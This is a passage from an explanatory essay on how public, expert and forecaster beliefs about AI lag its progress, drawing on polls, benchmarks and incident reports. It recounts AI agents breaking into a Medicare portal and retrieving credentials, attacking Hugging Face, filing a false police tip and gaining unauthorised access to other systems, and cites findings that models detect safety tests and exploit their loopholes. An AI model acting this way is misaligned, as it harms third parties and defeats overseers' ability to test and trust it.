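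Growth continued on the checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50 per cent, and the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the 80 per cent horizon is about seven hours. If it is 80 per cent, AI passed the eight-hour mark some time ago, as Naam's extended trend would also imply.

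The milestone that the median expert expected in 2030 is therefore either very close or already past. It is hard to say which because, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had not published an 80 per cent horizon for any of the newer frontier models by October. The public's forecast of 2037 could be right only if the seven-year trend stopped almost immediately.

### Experts have been late too

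LEAP's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent. A reader of the report pointed out that the set had only fifteen problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but it still reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

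Older forecasts also underestimated AI's progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected about 13 per cent by June 2022, but the best model reached 50 per cent.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, was larger. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to argue about dangers to humanity, and it also asked them about nearer events, including AI scores. The institute found in September 2025 that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH and two other benchmarks: MMLU, which consists of exam questions from 57 subjects, and QuaLITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. Both groups also underestimated how soon AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical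 Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The institute worked out how likely each group had thought the results that AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH by mid-2025 | 9% | 21% |
| Score on MMLU by mid-2025 | 7% | 25% |
| Score on QuaLITY by mid-2025 | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2% | 9% |

Well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, but four surprises in the same direction look like more than bad luck. The errors are related, though, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 would have got all four wrong. The superforecasters had an excellent record on politics and economics but did worse than the experts on these questions. By 2026 they gave an earlier date than the experts for eight-hour tasks, so at least some of them seem to have learned from their mistakes.

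Even people who study the trend for a living have had to revise their forecasts within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back on a forecast from 14 January that the 50 per cent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, about a working week. By early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra already thought the January forecast much too conservative.

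Predictions have also overestimated AI progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it didn't. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from April 2025, included a curve on which the 80 per cent horizon reached four hours by the end of that year, but four months into 2026 the record was still an hour and a half. The underestimates come mostly from surveys about particular benchmarks, and AI companies work hardest to improve their results on benchmarks. Specialists who were too cautious about benchmark results may be less cautious about how AI will change hospitals or schools.

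### Why staff at an AI company expect more

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. They disagreed about the future, as Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
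| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

Many people expect AI to advance quickly. Two in five adults expect a Nobel-level discovery within about four years. When the researchers fed people's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median adult's answers implied that the US economy would be growing by 5.4 per cent a year in 2030, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). That is more than twice its usual rate in recent decades. The median employee's answers implied 17.1 per cent.

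Sacher and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from people's experience of AI. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This link was about equally strong in both groups, so the groups don't seem to hold different theories of how the economy works. Their beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap in growth forecasts. This is plausible, because Anthropic's staff use AI for programming and research, where it is strongest, and have seen successive models up close. It also means that part of the gap reflects differences between jobs rather than disagreement. A nurse who expects AI to do a tenth of a nurse's work and a programmer who expects it to do most of a programmer's may both be right.

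The answers to the Nobel question can't be explained that way, since everybody was asked the same question. Self-selection surely matters, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Staff also have a financial interest in believing it, since many own shares in the company, which was about to sell stock to the public. Anthropic also ran the survey itself.

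LEAP's first three surveys provide some evidence on whether that interest distorts forecasts. People from the AI industry, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers made much the same predictions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. But just 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of the five leading AI companies, so the surveys are little evidence about people like Anthropic's staff.

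A METR investigation published in November 2026 tested insiders' claims by examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that AI capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an independent AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 six weeks before the report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and improving faster. Despite its commercial interest, Anthropic came closer to METR's finding than Greenblatt did, but outsiders can't fully check that finding because Anthropic removed key evidence from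 the published report.

### Why fast growth is hard to picture

People may also underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an imaginary pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In tests like this, it was common for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the right figure. Explaining exponential growth to them didn't help, and neither did daily experience with growth processes. Wagenaar and Han Timmers found in 1978 that showing people more data points didn't help either.

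The bias also appears outside the laboratory. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing by roughly the same amount each day, when they were doubling every few days. People the researchers helped to see the mistake became more supportive of social distancing.

LEAP's numbers allow a rough check of how much this explains. The 80 per cent horizon rose from 25 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 90 minutes in April 2026, or nearly eight minutes a month. A person who extended that as a straight line would expect it to reach eight hours in mid-2030. The 25 minutes comes from an older set of tasks, and allowing for that might move the date to 2031. The median expert said 2030, so a straight line fits the experts' answer well, although some of them may have known about the exponential trend and had reasons to think it would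 slow.

It doesn't fit the public's answer of 2037, which is about seven years later than even the straight line. People must have either expected progress to slow down a great deal, or had no clear idea of the trend and picked a year that sounded reasonably far away. The second seems more likely, because few people outside computing ever think about software tasks and success rates. If so, 2037 mostly reflects unfamiliarity rather than a considered view that AI will stall.

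Someone who knows about exponential growth can make the opposite mistake and assume it will never stop. Epidemics, for example, slow down as they run out of people to infect. METR had seen no sign of its trend slowing, but it points out that the early part of a curve that will eventually flatten looks just like an exponential, so the data can't show when the trend would flatten.

### Forecasts that events have not yet tested

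The widest claims about AI's future are still open, and so is the question of who is right about them. LEAP asks its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale that the American statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The panel answered in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later:

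| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public started lowest and moved least, so it fell further behind both the experts and the superforecasters. Its distance from the superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. These results show who changed their minds as AI improved, but nobody can say before 2040 who was right to do so. Individual forecasts also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15 per cent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one level.

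The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it existed before 2100, and if so, expected that in 2050. The superforecasters said 2047. The eight-hour milestone seems to be arriving early, so these dates may also prove too late, but forecasters who were wrong about coding tasks are not necessarily wrong about all other desk jobs. Anthropic's Nobel question is also unresolved, and people will disagree about what counts as a Nobel-level discovery.

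The institute that runs LEAP initially misreported one of its most widely repeated results. In the first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid one. In November 2025 a critic pointed out that the institute had asked the panel what percentage of its members would choose each description in 2030 as the best match. That percentage is different from the probability of the scenario, just as a pollster may predict that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote and be 90 per cent sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected its report within weeks. It now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, which is not an estimate of how likely that scenario is.

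The critic also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030 AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee. There was no slower option. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some on the panel thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Those panel members had a point about the software. A few months later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person about twelve hours, though those tasks were much tidier than most freelance jobs.

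## Do people understand the risks, or only worry about them?

The US public expects AI to improve more slowly than specialists do, yet most Americans already find its progress too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

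These answers show that people are uneasy, but not what they think would go wrong. Polls about risk often combine how much people fear a harm, what they want the government to do about it, and whether they know how it would happen. Someone may fear that AI will help terrorists make a biological weapon, and want strict laws against it, without knowing which part of the work AI would make easier. A biologist may know which part and be calm because the other parts are still hard.

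People can want rules for AI without being afraid of it, just as most people who favour aircraft inspections aren't afraid of flying. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. So at least 13 per cent supported the standards without sharing the concern.

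People can also believe a disaster is likely without giving it much priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters, and about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps those who thought extinction likely felt they could do nothing about it, or perhaps they chose "likely" without firmly believing it.

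### What people fear

For its first Public Record, Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked the ones that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64 per cent, cognitive dependency (relying on AI so much that one can no longer think for oneself) second at 56 per cent, and misinformation third at 52 per cent. These figures include everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they do not separate mild worry from severe worry.

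People did tell the harms apart. For 17 of the 20, most respondents said they weren't worried. They were more afraid of what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI than of AI "going rogue". But Anthropic points out that the most common fears have precedents in older technology, since machines have replaced workers before and social media has spread falsehoods. People may rank these harms highest because they are the most likely or the easiest to imagine.

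Surprisingly, people who worried about becoming dependent on AI were less likely to say that losing access to it tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives. About a fifth of them said so, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that most people fear something that hasn't happened to them yet. The worry may also lead people to use AI less, which keeps them from becoming dependent. Others may be worried for their children or pupils, since educators were among the occupations most concerned about dependency.

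People in Britain name similar harms in a different order. In a June survey by the UK's official statistics agency (ONS, 2026), 81 per cent of adults in Great Britain said AI could make it hard to tell whether news is fake, 77 per cent mentioned the use of personal data without consent and 63 per cent mentioned cybercrime. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten people in the United Kingdom expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest. By contrast, in a small German survey from 2023, before many people had used a chatbot at work, the 122 participants saw cybersecurity as the most pressing problem and thought threats to careers unlikely.

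People also tend to think that the harm will happen to somebody else. In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues also asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for three different parties:

| AI will be mostly or very... | Risky | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| for society | 49% | 26% |
| for the average American | 35% | 23% |
| for me personally | 24% | 25% |

It makes sense to rate society's risk higher than one's own. Damage to elections, for instance, harms a country more than it harms any one voter. The difference between the second and third rows is harder to justify, because the people in a representative sample are, taken together, the average American. About one in ten seem to exempt themselves from a risk they see for others. But they expect to benefit about as often as everyone else. Someone who sees AI scams as a danger to other people has little reason to learn how to recognise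 one.

### Where people think failures begin

To find out whether people know how AI causes harm, researchers have to get them to describe a harm. A Carnegie Mellon University team did this in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. The team wrote 24 short scenarios to illustrate a list of 12 failure modes, which are recurring ways an AI system, its makers or its users cause harm. Most scenarios involved an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, Waso cites a local law that doesn't exist and tells you that you may move your fence by two feet. In another, you ask for fun places nearby and Waso gives you a real person's name, address and phone number.

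Eight specialists in responsible AI checked the scenarios, with four judging each one. At least three of the four agreed with the intended failure mode in 21 of the 24 scenarios, and the team reconsidered the other three. It then assigned each of 960 Americans to a single scenario. Roughly half read only the beginning, such as a request to Waso for legal advice, and predicted what might go wrong. The rest also read the failure and said how likely something like it was in real life. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

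Of those who had to imagine a failure, 27 per cent described a hallucination and 28 per cent described some other poor answer, such as one that was too long or sounded robotic. Hardly anyone mentioned failures that begin before the user types anything, either in how companies collect their training data or in whether they explain a product's limits when they release it. People also rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is common in news reports of AI incidents.

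One scenario shows why the early failures are easy to miss. Your dog has diarrhoea, and a version of Waso that gives veterinary advice tells you that the dog is dying, recommends euthanasia and lists clinics that will do it. Most people would rightly call this a terrible answer. The researchers classed it as a failure to be open about the model's limits, because somebody released a veterinary chatbot without making clear what it couldn't judge. A user who sees only the bad answer will try to write a better question next time, but one who also knows about the decision to release the chatbot this way might ask why it was on sale.

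Participants knew more about failures they could have encountered themselves. They rated misuse as more likely than technical faults. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write their essays thought it very likely, but only one person thought the same about a chatbot that replied in gibberish. People who didn't use generative AI mentioned problems with data collection more often than users did. One non-user said generative AI was "built on the theft of intellectual properties", which suggests that some people avoid AI because of what they know about it.

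The study probably overstates what people miss, because people may know about a risk without mentioning it. The British figure of 77 per cent for the use of data without consent shows that many people recognise that problem when a survey raises it. The scenarios also asked people to picture themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves doing harm on purpose. But the study may also overstate the public's understanding, because 93 per cent of the participants used generative AI, far more than in the country as a whole. The researchers don't claim that their sample is representative. Each version of a scenario had only about twenty participants, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

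### Does ignorance explain the worry?

AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to more than 5,000 US adults and about 1,000 US-based experts who had written or presented AI research:

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to affect the US positively over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Feel more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
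| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Are very or extremely concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Are very or extremely concerned about people getting wrong information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |

According to the deficit model, people resist a technology because they lack knowledge about it, and they will come round once somebody explains it to them. On this view, the public worries about AI because it doesn't understand it. Critics of the model reply that people also disagree with experts because they have different values, because the harm would fall on them, or because they have good reason to distrust whoever is doing the explaining.

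The critics' best-known case comes from the hills of Cumbria in northern England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the pastures, and officials told farmers they couldn't sell their sheep for about three weeks. On some farms the restrictions lasted until 2012. The scientists had based their estimate on clay soils, which lock caesium in, but the hills are peaty. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist who interviewed the farmers, found that they had lost trust in scientists who ignored their knowledge of their own land, a problem that a leaflet about radioactivity wouldn't have solved.

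The evidence mostly doesn't show that people who know more about AI worry less about it, as we would expect if ignorance explained the worry. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried about job loss than people who had finished their education at high school or earlier. YouGov found in March 2026 that 41 per cent of Americans, and 43 per cent of those who had worked in the technology industry, were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI, and its statistical model, built largely on people's backgrounds, explained only 8 per cent of the differences in how worried they were.

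One Anthropic result seems to support the deficit model. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of people who didn't use it at all. But the Rutgers survey showed that daily users know hardly more about AI than other people, so knowledge is unlikely to explain why they worry less. Early adopters may be more optimistic to begin with. The pattern also reversed in an older YouGov poll, where 63 per cent of frequent users were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used it. According to the Carnegie Mellon team's summary, one study that separated knowledge of ChatGPT from use of it found that people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it were more likely to see its benefits.

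Exposure to harm explains part of the gap better. The experts and the public in Pew's surveys were equally worried about wrong information, which can mislead anyone. They differed most about jobs, and AI researchers had unusually good job prospects in 2024. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) suggest self-interest as one reason for a similar gap. They asked 76 people who develop or study AI and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, whether companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without permission. Thirty-one per cent of the practitioners said yes, compared with 4 per cent of the public. The respondents were volunteers, so the exact figures mean little. But the disagreement is about whose consent matters, so teaching people how neural networks work would not resolve it.

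Distrust also plays a part. Only 15 per cent of Anthropic's respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. People who answer this way are distinguishing experts who sell the product from experts who don't, rather than rejecting expertise. This is close to what philosophers advise laypeople to do.

The deficit model fails as a general explanation of public worry, but people do have gaps in their knowledge. Someone who has never thought about how a company collects data or decides to release a product can't object to either, and may keep blaming the chatbot or themselves when something goes wrong. Teaching people about these practices could easily make them more worried.

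### Experts disagree about extinction

Experts disagree about the largest risk, that AI could cause human extinction, so the public has no agreed answer to learn. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad, but between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, put it at 10 per cent or more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while experts on AI put it at 3 per cent. Months of argument hardly brought the two groups closer. The three researchers who shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think the danger is serious, and Yann LeCun has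 dismissed it.

A person who understands this subject would therefore know that experts disagree, and roughly by how much. Polls don't ask about that. They ask people for their own opinion, and the result depends heavily on the question. A survey that YouGov carried out for Yahoo News in October 2025, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes, adds another version:

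| What people agreed with | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is likely that AI will make humanity extinct (US voters) | June 2026 | 27% |
| I am concerned that a technology will end the human race (US) | March 2026 | 41% |
| It is likely that AI will destroy humanity (US) | October 2025 | 53% |
| I am concerned that AI could threaten human survival (US) | September 2026 | 73% |

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in a poll. Some people answer according to how probable they think the disaster is, others according to how bad it would be, and anyone can be concerned that something "could" happen, even if they think it improbable. "Likely" isn't much clearer. In the older YouGov poll, 44 per cent of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62 per cent said the same of an act of God and 25 per cent of an alien invasion. Many people who choose "somewhat likely" probably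 mean that they wouldn't rule it out, in which case their views may be closer to the experts' than the headlines suggest. Researchers could check by asking people to give the probability as a number and briefly explain how it would happen.

### What changed in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X that went viral. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and news organisations around the world reported the estimate.

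Pollsters began polling at once. On 16 September, The Express Tribune's headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gave the impression that the warnings had frightened people. They may have, but a majority had already called the destruction of humanity likely in the Yahoo News survey eleven months earlier. June's 27 per cent and September's 73 per cent can't be compared because they come from different questions. Only polls that repeat a question word for word can show a change, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare.

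On one such question, from Quinnipiac, 53 per cent of Americans said in September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The share had been growing before March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described views of AI as souring over the previous year. The three weeks of alarming news do not seem to have increased the share.

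Other evidence suggests that concern did rise. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the same month. Concern in Britain was already high, with 75 per cent of the 1,287 UK adults in an earlier YouGov poll concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The American results don't necessarily conflict. Coxon and Hubinger were warning of a catastrophe, not of chatbots making daily life worse, so a person could take them seriously and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as before.

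The change was also uneven. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44. Both groups had lived through the same AI progress, so evidence alone should have moved both, and politics probably now influences people's answers. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 49 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI mostly or very risky for society. In September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Those two questions differ, but the shift among liberals makes it less likely that the wording alone explains the new gap.

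Because YouGov's comparison starts in 2023, it can't show how much of the liberal increase came in September. Some worries were already growing before then. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that Pew's June survey found rising concern among young adults. According to TechSpot's *Pew survey*, an article on the same results, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent two years before. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited. That share jumped from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT arrived, and has changed little since. Being able to try ChatGPT seems to have changed more minds than several years of warnings.

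None of these polls shows whether people learned anything in September. People can reasonably become more worried when insiders with a financial reason to keep quiet say they are frightened. But a person can remember that the chance was put at one in ten without ever hearing how an AI might come to act against its makers. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose the agents, even after weeks of news about rogue AI. Anthropic's respondents had also put misuse first ten months earlier. Either people had a settled view that the news gave them no reason to change, or they hadn't followed the argument closely enough to change it.

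A knowledge test given before and after Coxon resigned would help to decide between these, but no pollster seems to have run one. The Rutgers group is in the best position to do it, because it finished its own test five weeks before the resignation. It could give the same statements to a new sample to see whether scores rose along with attention. It would also need to add a question about how an AI might do harm without being told to.

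## How much of AI progress can outsiders see, and how late?

A knowledge test can only cover published facts. People can guess about AI developments before evidence is available, sometimes correctly, but they can't understand them until it is. Part of the lag between AI progress and public belief therefore builds up before any news reaches the public.

### Models that only their makers can test

Companies use frontier models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Australians learned of one such model in September 2026 because it had broken into a government website. OpenAI said that the model was experimental, that the company never meant to release it, and that it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

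In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Fortune (2026), an internal research prototype led the attack together with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. OpenAI had let the models write far more reasoning than usual before acting. So customers who test GPT-5.6 Sol may not see everything it can do when OpenAI lets it reason for longer.

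These cases show that companies run models outsiders can't examine, but not that those models are much stronger than public ones. An experimental model may be worse than the public product at most things. Better evidence of their strength comes from what unreleased models achieve, such as finding the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

Outsiders can only guess how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Suppose the company keeps each new model to itself for six months, and the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months. The internal model could then do tasks nearly three times as long. Someone who answered every survey question correctly from public evidence would still be six months behind the company.

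### Incidents surface months later

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given the model the ordinary research task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figure, it got into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

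Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November give most of the dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
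| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |

The breach was in the news by 24 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reported Anthony Albanese's complaint about the company's delay.

OpenAI replied that it had found the breach while reviewing old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) says the company waited another month because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that Jason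 Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered to Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

The wait for a full account is harder to justify because the account was wrong. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The apology eighteen days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

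OpenAI's silence after it discovered the breach accounts for only 29 of the 97 days between the breach and the news reports. Before that, the company had apparently not noticed the breach for up to 54 days. The last 14 days passed after it had told the government, which it did by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public that staff checked once a day. Stricter reporting rules would have shortened the 29-day silence, but only closer monitoring of the model could have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

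The Philadelphia case took about as long. On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was on a police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

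According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police replied that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The Business Times reported in October that the police also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic published its account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company said that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

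Companies can miss an incident even when they search for it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, from January, which the search missed and staff found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Much of the review has to be automated with AI at that scale, so outsiders depend on one AI system to detect incidents caused by another.

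Outsiders sometimes find an incident first. In early September, four independent researchers described how OpenAI's agents had made nearly 18,000 posts on a German wiki. NDTV reports that the researchers found the posts by accident, more than two months after the activity stopped on 22 June. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI disputes that its agents' behaviour was hacking.

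The delays in these cases probably understate the usual delay, because the slowest cases haven't become public yet. An incident from June that becomes public next year will raise the average, and one that never becomes public won't be included in it.

### When a benchmark wears out

Benchmarks should let outsiders follow progress without waiting for an incident, but they now quickly become too easy to measure it. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be usefully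 compared.

A saturated test can't show how fast AI is improving. If success follows the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses for its time horizons, an improvement big enough to raise one model's score from 50 to 73 per cent would raise another's from 97.6 to only 99.1, which is less than one extra problem on a test of fifty. A graph of the best scores would flatten even if AI were improving as fast as ever, and a reader could easily conclude that progress had stopped.

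The test also cannot show which of two leading models is better, because a difference of one problem may be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key. It remains useful for judging weaker models, and it shows that the best ones can solve problems of this kind, but it doesn't show whether they can solve harder ones. Similarly, a test that no model can pass doesn't distinguish a promising model from a hopeless one. The hardest tier of FrontierMath was informative for about fourteen months, not much longer than some surveys take to reach the public.

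A test can also stop being useful before any model gets full marks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped prepare in 2024, consists of real programming problems from open-source projects. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI explains on its page about the test that models had seen some of the problems during training, and that many of the automatic checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in advance raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so a model's real ability could be above or below its score.

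Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, that models more often than before distinguish safety tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model could then behave well during testing but differently with users, and even the company releasing it wouldn't know beforehand.

When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, on which the same models score badly. A newspaper reader who sees a score of 97 per cent in September and 12 per cent in October may think AI got worse unless they know the test changed.

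### Surveys of the public are slow too

The evidence about what people believe also arrives late. The dates below are for surveys that earlier sections used:

| Survey | Fieldwork | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US public and AI experts | August–October 2024 | April 2025 | 5 months |
| Ipsos, 30 countries | March–April 2025 | June 2025 | 2 months |
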